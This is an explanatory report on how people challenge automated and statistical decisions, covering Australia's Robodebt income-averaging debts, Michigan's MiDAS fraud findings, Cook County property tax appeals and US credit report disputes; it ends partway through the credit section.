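People who challenged Australia's automated welfare debts often won, but the government kept raising debts by the same method. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. A tribunal member ruled its method unlawful in March 2017, more than two and a half years before the scheme stopped. Michigan used a comparable system, MiDAS, to accuse unemployed people of fraud. In both places, software inferred an overpayment from averaged income, and the person accused had to show that the inference was wrong.

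### Spreading a year's income over 26 fortnights

Most of the detail on Robodebt comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when income is low. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the welfare office, while employers reported totals to the tax office. Robodebt compared the two and, if the recipient did not explain a difference, divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review.

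Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight (in Australian dollars) from July to December, then stops work to study. From January to June she earns nothing and lawfully receives a student benefit of $450 a fortnight. Under the rules invented for this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $400. Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year, which runs from July to June.

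| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $450 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $150 |

The software calculates that she received $300 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or $3,900 in total. The scheme's 10 percent penalty brings the alleged debt to $4,290, although she owes nothing.

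If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have spread the $26,000 over 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, much like the woman in the example.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which hardly any recipients had. An analysis for the royal commission, summarised by Austaxpolicy, found that fewer than 3 percent of earners on youth payments and about 5 percent of earners on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year.

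### Making recipients disprove the debt

The government had compared tax and welfare records for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to supply exact pay records. Under Robodebt, the government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly without staff.

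The scheme's letters told people to explain the difference online. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, used averaging to calculate a debt for people who did not reply or whose explanation it rejected. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

Many people had no way to prove what they had earned. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people had left a job on bad terms or did not want a former boss to know they had received welfare. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and it sent many letters to former recipients' old addresses.

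Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. It therefore had good reason to expect it would use averaging in most cases. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

Normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Robodebt instead required welfare recipients to disprove the debt, even though officials could legally require employers to hand over pay records and recipients could only ask for them. Anyone who did nothing was assigned a debt by default, including people who had never seen the letter.

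### How many people appealed

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at $1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Recipients could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could make a fresh decision. The Australian Greens' press release *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) cites figures from a Senate hearing showing that 450 people lodged first appeals with the tribunal between July 2016 and March 2018. That is fewer than one for every 200 people who already had averaged debts by January 2017, a far lower rate than the 11.5 percent of denials appealed in Medicare Advantage.

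The tribunal had decided 416 of those appeals, setting aside 141 debts (34 percent), varying 10 and leaving 265 unchanged. Anyone looking only at this overturn rate might have concluded that two thirds of the debts were sound.

The results were very different in decisions that dealt with the averaging method itself. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal, reports that members questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt in 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. Members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about another 114, so they doubted the method in roughly four out of five of these decisions. The two sets of figures cover different periods and kinds of case, but the contrast suggests that an appellant's chances depended partly on whether anyone raised the legal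 point.

Even the decisions that accepted averaging gave the department weak support. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that they were made without considering the statute and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, made the best-known of these rulings in March 2017. Before deciding, he asked the department to address specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It replied in writing but skipped two of the questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling.

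Carney's ruling settled only the case before him. When the tribunal told the department to recalculate a debt from other evidence, it did so for that person but went on averaging everyone else's income. It justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected the method. It also failed to tell members hearing later cases about Carney's ruling, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

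Secrecy made this much easier. First-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would probably have produced a published decision, but the department never appealed an adverse ruling. The reason, according to an internal recommendation from May 2018, was that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The law required the head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the head about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read the 2017 ruling. The staff who decided whether debts were correct therefore worked under someone who did not know the strongest argument against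 those debts.

Losing also cost the government very little. The average debt was about $4,100 per person, so cancelling 431 average debts would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1 percent of the money demanded. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Australia's ombudsman, who can look beyond individual cases, investigated Robodebt in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him new legal advice supporting averaging and at first withheld its 2014 advice opposing the practice. When he asked for the earlier advice, officials untruthfully claimed that the scheme had changed since. He reported that the debts were accurate based on the information available to the system, and ministers cited his report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. In 2019 he planned to discuss Robodebt's legality in a second report, but he removed that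 part after the head of Human Services told him the legal position was "not uncertain", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

### What ended Robodebt

Officials received at least five serious legal warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | Cabinet proposal says income assessment will not change |
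| March 2017 | Carney rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | No appeal, and averaging continues |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in draft that averaging is not permissible | Social Services never has the draft completed |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors find no legal basis for averaging in a court case | Human Services avoids a ruling and seeks a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged data cannot prove a debt without further evidence | Averaging stops in November |

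The last two warnings resulted from lawsuits by two women. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, ran both cases. After Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Amato sued that June. The Solicitor-General's opinion was against the government, which settled her case and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not establish her debt.

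On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Two court cases had brought about this change after hundreds of tribunal decisions had failed to. A Federal Court ruling would have been public and settled the law for everyone, though judges are probably no better than tribunal members at spotting a bad calculation.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. This finally corrected the problem across the whole system, including for people who had never appealed.

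### The settlements

Recipients began a class action on the day averaging stopped. The Federal Court approved a $112 million settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included, so it compensated people for being without their money but not for their distress.

The royal commission, which reported in 2023, released thousands of documents, including many that the government had not disclosed in the original lawsuit. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Two recipients sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal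 and administrative costs. Attorney-General Rowland's announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on 23 June 2026.

People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed $1,750 without supplying evidence. Those who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show the debt caused them loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide.

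People who found their old payslips and received a debt calculated from them get nothing. The judge considered this fair because nobody had raised an unlawful debt against them. But they had done the department's investigative work for it, after receiving letters that wrongly implied they had no choice.

The new settlement again requires people to act. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required them to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their claim, although the court later accepted registrations until 15 May. According to SBS News, about 125,000 people registered, at most 29 percent of the 433,000. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government. Individual assessments need evidence from claimants, but the government already has records of who repaid what, so it could in principle have sent the fixed $1,750 to people who had not registered.

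### Fraud by questionnaire in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A federal appeals court described the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the plaintiffs' allegations. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records, and could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have hidden wages.

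MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the person had intentionally given false information, without explaining what had raised the suspicion. People had ten days to answer, and the agency often put the questionnaire in an online account that former claimants had no reason to check. If they did not answer, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal, whether or not they had seen the notice.

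The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. It then re-examined its earlier findings. Its first check covered 22,427 automated findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. People usually quote that figure, but the completed review was larger.

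| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that makes about 44,000 false findings of fraud, or 70 percent of the total. Some of the people accused may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, so the figures do not show how many owed nothing. The cases that staff handled may also have differed from the rest. Even so, the error rate with staff involved was too high to defend.

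Michigan's review is unusually valuable because it included findings that nobody had appealed. The agency found that most of its automated findings were wrong. No comparable check exists for the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials.

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had seized, filed a class action in state court in September 2015. The state argued that he had sued too late because the six-month limit for suing ran from the agency's finding against him. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the limit ran from the seizure of his money. In 2022, it held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. By then,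 the agency had refunded money it had wrongly collected.

### Who makes an appeal possible

Masterton and Amato had lawyers, but most people who receive an official letter do not. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how such people contest decisions. They interviewed applicants, support workers, lawyers and officials involved in two processes that did not use algorithms: applications for land deeds by Indigenous Irula families in the Chennai area of India, and efforts to get or keep housing assistance in the Boston area.

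In both India and Boston, intermediaries (charity workers, case managers and lawyers) did much of the work. In India, coordinators from a local charity prepared applications, kept dated copies and had officials sign them at each follow-up, so that nobody could later claim the application had never arrived. Boston applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters, the same time MiDAS gave people accused of fraud, and case managers helped them prepare.

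One Boston applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, won an appeal without ever understanding why the authority had turned her down, although her case manager understood the reason. She had not wanted to appeal because she did not want to cause trouble, and she said she would not appeal again. A clearer explanation of the refusal would probably not have changed her mind.

Lawyers also knew which facts mattered legally. A tenant facing the loss of her housing might apologise for what had happened and promise that it would not happen again. Her lawyer would give the authority a reason to change its decision by explaining that she was in treatment and that her doctor would review her medication.

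Karusala and colleagues found many of their Boston participants through lawyers and case managers, so people who appeal successfully on their own may be missing from the study. The study is also small and cannot show how much an intermediary raises the chance of winning. But it convincingly explains why so few people use a right to appeal that is printed at the bottom of a letter.

The study suggests that designers ask every applicant whether an advocate should contact them, and let applicants name a case manager who also receives official letters. If Robodebt had sent copies to case managers, someone who could act might have seen a letter even when it went to an old address. The study also proposes that software ask for more information before refusing a borderline case. That would not have fixed Robodebt, which asked for information but treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt, because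 such requests protect people only if the agency has to investigate when nobody answers.

Intermediaries are scarce. Most legal services in the Boston area focused on people about to lose their housing, and fewer helped people whose applications had failed, so offering everyone an advocate would require paying for more of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. Funding these services seems one of the cheaper ways to prevent another Robodebt, given what two legal aid cases achieved.

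Intermediaries can also turn individual complaints into a change of practice. In the Chennai area, officials had repeatedly refused widows' benefits to women whose husbands had disappeared, because the women had no death certificates. The women went as a group to the district's chief official, the press reported it, and they got their benefit cards at once. Near Boston, legal advocates persuaded housing authorities to check fewer years of applicants' criminal records, which helped people who had never met a lawyer.

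### Rulings as evidence

The tribunal appeals had effects beyond the individual cases. Carney's time on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and in 2018 he published an article on the legal faults in averaging. Another tribunal member relied on it in a decision that year, and the article and decision together led Social Services to seek the outside legal advice of August 2018. The commission later used the 431 decisions to show how often officials had disregarded the tribunal. Justice Beach cited the tribunal's decisions in his account of the government's unlawful conduct, and thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the years from 2017, when the problems were apparent.

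Without appeals, it would have been harder to show that officials had been warned. That is a good reason to keep appeals, but a much weaker reason to rely on them to prevent harm. The evidence became useful to the public only when a body with the power to demand documents collected it, years after the debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that the judge who approved the 2021 settlement said that heeding the tribunal, or appealing to a court, could have avoided the hardship.

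Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Its president must inform ministers of systemic problems, and the tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can also issue guidance that most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou believes these measures together would have stopped Robodebt, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. This gap is serious because the department tried that with Masterton.

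The new rules also do not require an agency to accept a tribunal's interpretation of the law. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how Social Services was recalculating some other debts, which involved a different way of spreading income across fortnights. That October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation. Its position was public this time, so lawyers and journalists could challenge its reasoning, but people with similar debts who wanted the tribunal's interpretation applied would still have had to appeal.

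## Property tax appeals in Cook County

Robodebt appeals did not help people who had not appealed, but a successful property tax appeal in Cook County, Illinois, which covers Chicago and its suburbs, raises taxes for owners who did not appeal. The Real Deal's *Commercial property tax appeals cost Cook County homeowners $2B* (2025) explains that Illinois requires city councils, school districts and other local bodies to set their budgets before property is valued. They request a fixed sum, so when one owner pays less, the others pay more.

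### How a model values a home

A county official called the assessor has to estimate what every home would sell for, although few homes sell in any given year. Errors in these estimates change homeowners' tax bills. In an example from Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments*, a town taxes property at 1 percent, so the owner of a $200,000 home should pay $2,000 a year. If the assessor values the home at $300,000, the owner pays $3,000.

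Large counties value homes with a statistical model. The model uses recent sales to estimate how much each feature (floor area, bathrooms, age) affects the price, adds an amount for the location, and applies the resulting formula to homes that did not sell.

Much of the error comes from how the model values location. Suppose two houses of the same size and age, in different neighbourhoods, would sell for $150,000 and $250,000. If the model treats both neighbourhoods as one area, it may value each house at $200,000. This overvalues the cheaper house by a third and undervalues the more expensive one by a fifth, and both owners get the same tax bill. Assessments are called regressive when they value cheap homes at a higher share of their true value than expensive ones.

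Models also lack information about the inside of a home, so they can easily overvalue one in poor repair.

### The racial gap in assessments

Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, measured how these errors fall on different racial groups across the United States. For about 6.9 million homes that had sold, they divided the assessment by the sale price in the same year and used mortgage records to identify the owner's race. They compared owners only within areas where the same set of governments taxes every home, so that differences in tax rates or public services could not affect the result. They left out California, where state law tightly limits how fast assessments can rise.

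Relative to sale price, assessments were 12.7 percent higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8 percent higher for Black and Hispanic owners together. That cost a typical minority homeowner an extra $300 to $390 a year. Minority sellers got 2 to 3 percent more than white sellers for comparable homes, so lower sale prices don't explain the gap.

Slightly more than half of the gap was between neighbourhoods. Assessments closely matched the market on features of the house but responded too little to features of the neighbourhood. Because American cities are segregated, errors in valuing neighbourhoods produce racial disparities in assessments, even if the model contains no racial data and nobody intends them.

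The rest of the gap, about 5 to 6 percent, was between owners in the same area of roughly 1,200 people. Neighbourhood-level errors cannot explain that, so Avenancio-León and Howard looked at appeals.

### Who appeals and who wins

Cook County normally reassesses each home every three years. The owner then has a month to appeal to the Assessor's Office, usually by arguing that its records describe the home wrongly or that similar homes have lower values. After the office finalises its values, the owner has another month to appeal to the Board of Review, a separate county agency. Homeowners do not need a lawyer for either appeal. A reduction normally lasts until the next reassessment.

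Avenancio-León and Howard matched their data with Cook County appeals from 2002 to 2015 and compared owners in the same small area in the same year.

| Step | County average | Difference for Black owners |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Wins, if they appeal | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction in value, if they win | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

Each difference is small, but all three widened the gap between Black and white neighbours, by a total of about 0.2 percent of a home's assessed value in each year's round of appeals. Over 14 years, the median time an owner stays in a home there, that would add up to 2.8 percent, or about half the gap within neighbourhoods.

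The estimate of one half is rough because it assumes that the advantage builds up from year to year, whereas valuing homes from scratch every three years would wipe out earlier reductions. Some of the advantage seems to last, because the same home's assessment grew faster under a Black or Hispanic owner than under a white one.

Research by the economist Daniel McMillen, summarised by Avenancio-León and Howard, found that appeals in Cook County brought assessments closer to the county's target overall. But appeals also made assessments more regressive, largely because owners of the most over-assessed properties filed few of them. An office that judged appeals only by average accuracy would have concluded that they worked well.

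### An example with a fixed total

Appeals can create inequality even when the original errors were equal. Suppose a town has 200 homes, each worth $200,000, and the model values each at $220,000. The town needs $800,000, so it sets a tax rate of 1.82 percent and each owner pays $4,000. The overvaluation costs nobody anything, because with correct values the town would have set a rate of 2 percent and each owner would still have paid $4,000.

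Now 30 of the 100 owners in group A appeal, and 10 of the 100 in group B. All of them win, and their values fall to the correct $200,000. At the old rate each would save $364, but the town would be short of money, so the rate rises to 1.85 percent.

| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who appealed | $4,000 | $3,704 |
| Owner who did not appeal | $4,000 | $4,074 |
| Group A average | $4,000 | $3,963 |
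| Group B average | $4,000 | $4,037 |

The reviewers made no mistakes in correcting 40 wrong values, but group B now pays $74 more per home than group A. If all 200 owners had appealed, everyone would be paying $4,000 again, and the town would have processed 200 appeals without changing anyone's bill.

### The county's own figures

*A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Cook County Treasurer's Office, 2025) analysed more than 2 million appeals from 2021 to 2023 and estimated how they changed people's tax bills.

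| Median household income in the neighbourhood | Homes appealed per year | Appeals won | Change in all home tax bills | Change for owners who did not appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11% | 38% | +9.8% | +11.1% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25% | 38% | +7.5% | +8.5% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% | 44% | +5.2% | +7.3% |

Owners in mostly white neighbourhoods appealed 35.5 percent of their assessments, compared with 14 percent in mostly Latino neighbourhoods and 11 percent in mostly Black ones. The gap remained between neighbourhoods with similar incomes. Those who appealed got similar percentage reductions, so the main difference was in who appealed. One reason is that lawyers usually take a share of the savings, so they look for clients with expensive homes.

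Bills rose nearly everywhere because most of the reductions went to businesses. Almost 64 percent of business properties appealed each year, and businesses won 90 percent of the total reduction in assessed value. Their taxes fell by about $3.3 billion over three years, of which $1.9 billion moved onto homes. The other $1.4 billion was in special districts that collect tax on the growth in local property values. These districts receive less when values fall, so even in Cook County the total tax collected is not completely fixed.

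The last column of the table shows that bills rose more in the poorest areas even among people who did not appeal, so homeowners' own appeals cannot account for the whole difference between rich and poor neighbourhoods. Many of the poorest areas are in Chicago, where businesses make up about half the tax base and their reductions had the largest effect on everyone else.

Comparing two neighbourhoods within Chicago mostly removes that problem. In a low-income, mostly Latino part of Gage Park, 5.2 percent of homeowners appealed in 2021 and 2.8 percent got a reduction. In a wealthy, mostly white part of North Center, more than 60 percent appealed and 41.5 percent got a reduction. Appeals raised total home taxes by 22.8 percent in the Gage Park area and 14.4 percent in the North Center area.

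Appeal rates were also low that year partly because the Assessor's Office had lowered its initial values in several mostly Black communities, which gave owners there less reason to object.

### A better model and published code

Fritz Kaegi became assessor in December 2018, after the Chicago Tribune reported that the old system was unfair. His office hired data scientists, who built a new machine-learning model. In Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023), Christopher Berry, a University of Chicago professor who had criticised the old assessments, said that some cheaper homes had been assessed at 25 or even 45 percent more than they were worth, and that this over-assessment was "almost entirely gone".

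Berry's finding was preliminary and covered values before appeals. The Treasurer's Office cites later work from Berry's research centre, which found a dramatic improvement since 2018. It also found that, as of 2023, cheaper homes still had somewhat higher assessments relative to their value. Similar homes still got different values more often than professional standards allow.

*Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, reports another University of Chicago study, which found that the reforms had lowered taxes on low- and mid-priced homes. The $1.9 billion saving happens to equal the amount that appeals moved from businesses to homes, but the two figures measure different things, so they do not cancel out.

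Unlike an appeal, the model helps people who don't file one. It can also be simple. Avenancio-León and Howard showed that a method based on public price indexes for each ZIP code could remove up to 70 percent of the racial inequality they found.

Kaegi's office also published the code for its models of houses and condominiums, along with regular comparisons of assessments and sale prices. Outsiders can now check the models, but the effect of publishing them is hard to separate from the effect of improving them.

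Even a much better model will value some homes very inaccurately, and their owners will still need a way to appeal. Ewing (2026), in *Riverdale homeowner's nearly $17K tax bill raises questions about Cook County assessments*, reports on a bill that critics of the system called an extreme outlier.

### Outreach and reductions without an appeal

The Assessor's Office and the Board of Review hold hundreds of workshops a year to help people appeal. In one Chicago ward, the alderman mails an appeal form to every homeowner. But Impact for Equity's *Appealing to Reason* (2026) found that most appeal materials are only in English and that the online system works poorly on phones.

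Appeals to the Board of Review rose from over 273,000 for the 2024 tax year to over 290,000 for 2025, even though assessments had become more accurate. Impact for Equity attributes this partly to steep rises in bills after reassessments, and partly to owners who routinely appeal every year. The totals are not broken down by neighbourhood, so they do not show whether outreach has narrowed the gap in appeals between rich and poor areas. If the extra appeals come mainly from rich areas, bills in poor areas will go up again. Successful appeals may also prompt more appeals by pushing up other people's bills.

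Automatic reductions would avoid this. The lower initial values of 2021 had that effect in several Black communities, since owners got them without filing anything. State law lets the assessor revise assessments in any year "as appears to be just". When several owners on a street win for the same reason, the office could in principle use that power to give their neighbours the same reduction. In the example, extending the correction to all 200 homes would bring every bill back to $4,000.

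Condominium owners already have something similar, because their associations often appeal for the whole building. These appeals generally widen the disparities, because more than 71 percent of condominiums are in mostly white neighbourhoods. But in Armour Square and Oakland, two small low-income areas of Chicago, condominium appeals had high success rates, and home tax bills rose by 11.3 and 15.3 percent, against 16.4 percent citywide. When someone organises them, collective appeals seem to work for poorer owners too.

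### The dispute over business values

Assessor Kaegi's office blames the Board of Review for undoing its work. A spokesperson for the office told Axios that the Board had cut $17.3 billion from commercial values, leaving growth of only $5.2 billion out of a potential $22.5 billion (*Property taxes hit low-income areas hard*, 2025). Samantha Steele, a Board commissioner, replied that "the Assessor has been overvaluing properties". Kaegi's examples of the Board's cuts include a 39 percent reduction for Trump Tower (Schulte, *Cook County assessor, Board of Review blame each other*, 2025).

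According to a summary by the Treasurer's Office, an independent study that the county commissioned in 2024 found fault with both the assessor and the Board. In Chicago, the assessor had set business property values too high overall. The Board's cuts brought them to about the right level, although the most valuable buildings ended up too low. In the southern suburbs, the assessor's values were right and the Board cut them too much. In the northern suburbs, both set values too low.

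Much of the $1.9 billion may therefore have corrected overvaluation, especially in Chicago, where the shift onto homeowners was largest. That weakens the case against the Board, but it does not justify the difference between Gage Park and North Center. Homeowners in both places had to cover the businesses' savings, and only one group appealed in large numbers.

The quality of the evidence is also disputed. The Assessor's Office checked 60 appraisals that owners had submitted in commercial appeals and found that they understated market values by 38 percent, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Assessor’s Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings*. The sample is small, and the office was defending its own valuations.

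The shift appears smaller in some places. *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (Cook County Assessor's Office) reports that homes' share of the northern suburbs' tax base rose from 66 to 68 percent after the 2025 reassessment and appeals, compared with a rise from 63 to 67 percent in 2022. *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board* (Quig, 2026) reports that Kaegi lost the March 2026 Democratic primary to Hynes, who promises to ease tensions with the Board. Better relations will benefit homeowners only if the two offices agree on accurate values.

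### What applies to other systems

The fixed total is unusual. When a Medicare Advantage patient wins an appeal, the insurer pays, and no other patient automatically loses care. When a welfare recipient successfully contested a Robodebt debt, the government bore the cost. The closest parallels are systems that allocate a limited number of places, such as a public housing waiting list, where moving one applicant up moves others down.

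Unequal use of appeals widens disparities even when the total tax collected is not fixed. Suppose the town in the example kept its rate at 1.82 percent and collected less revenue. People who did not appeal would still pay $4,000, but group A's average would fall to $3,891 and group B's to $3,964. The gap would be $73 instead of $74. The fixed total mainly determines who pays for the reductions.

Appeals are also one-sided in most systems, because people rarely contest errors in their favor, such as a home value that is too low or an exam grade that is too high. In Cook County, wealthier owners appealed more often even though the old system was more likely to have undervalued their homes, so some appeals probably lowered values that were already too low.

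Every property sale provides a fairly independent check on the assessment model, an advantage that most decision systems lack. Researchers could use sales to measure the bias among people who never appealed, and the county could tell whether a new model had reduced it. Michigan had to re-examine tens of thousands of fraud findings to learn as much about MiDAS.

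## Credit files and loan refusals: disputes, explanations and recourse

A bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so wrong refusals come to light mainly when applicants object. In the United States, an applicant who is refused a loan can dispute information in her credit file, and the lender must tell her its main reasons for refusing. Neither right guarantees that anyone will reconsider the refusal.

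### Disputing an item in a credit file

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep credit files on most American adults. Lenders send these credit bureaus records of each borrower's debts and payments, and buy reports from them when somebody applies for a loan. Nobody can opt out, but since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has given people the right to dispute errors.

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out the current rules. Consumers can dispute an item for free. Within five business days of receiving a dispute, the credit bureau must notify the lender that supplied the item and pass on all relevant information from the consumer. The bureau has 30 days to complete a "reasonable reinvestigation", or up to 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete any item that it finds to be wrong or cannot verify.

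That last rule favours the consumer, because a debt comes off the file if the lender fails to confirm it. Robodebt put the burden on the recipient, treating a failure to reply as proof of a debt.

According to the law firm Cento Law, the bureau sends the lender an electronic form through a shared system called e-OSCAR, and the lender returns it with an answer. The form classifies the dispute with a short code, such as one for an account that belongs to somebody else. Software can process the code quickly, but the code does not convey the consumer's reasons or evidence, so it matters a great deal whether the bureau also sends the supporting documents.

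The rules require the bureau to consider what the consumer submits, but do not otherwise say what makes a reinvestigation "reasonable". In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued Experian, accusing it of "sham investigations". The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Experian sometimes failed to send consumers' documents to lenders, and that it accepted lenders' answers even when they were improbable or illogical. Experian denies the allegations. According to the CFPB, the court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence after a further ruling in January 2026.

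ProPublica (2026), an American investigative news organisation, followed one consumer's dispute. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan in her credit file. The loan had lowered her credit score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. All three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, but did not address her documents. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued all three credit bureaus in January 2026.

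Staffing may explain some of this. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes about 38 million items. If they had examined every item themselves, working 250 eight-hour days a year, they would have had about 32 seconds for each. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff, but would not give a number.

The dispute rules do not require a lender to reconsider a refused application, even if the consumer's dispute succeeds and the bureau deletes the disputed item. If she asks, the bureau must tell companies that received her report in the past six months, and employers that received it in the past two years, about the deletion. If the bureau keeps the item, she can add a statement to her file, though a scoring formula will probably ignore it. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it.

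### How often files are wrong, and how often bureaus correct them

For its classic 2013 study of credit report errors, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their reports with expert help. About one in four found a possible error that might affect their credit score, and one in five got a correction from at least one bureau. About one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

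The study is old, but its design is still useful because it included people who had not complained, as did Michigan's review of its fraud findings. Four in five people who filed disputes got some change to their report, though some of those changes may have removed accurate items that a lender had failed to confirm.

The bureaus do not publish how many of the disputes filed directly with them lead to a correction. The recent public figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million credit and consumer reporting complaints in 2025, of which 5.1 million concerned the three bureaus. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a file, in 40 percent of the credit reporting complaints they received, and only an explanation in 51 percent.

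The 40 percent average combines companies with very different rates of relief. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate fell by about half between the summer and October of 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline. If each bureau had received a third of the 5.1 million complaints, Experian would have given relief in fewer than 17,000 cases. Yet the CFPB reports that the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

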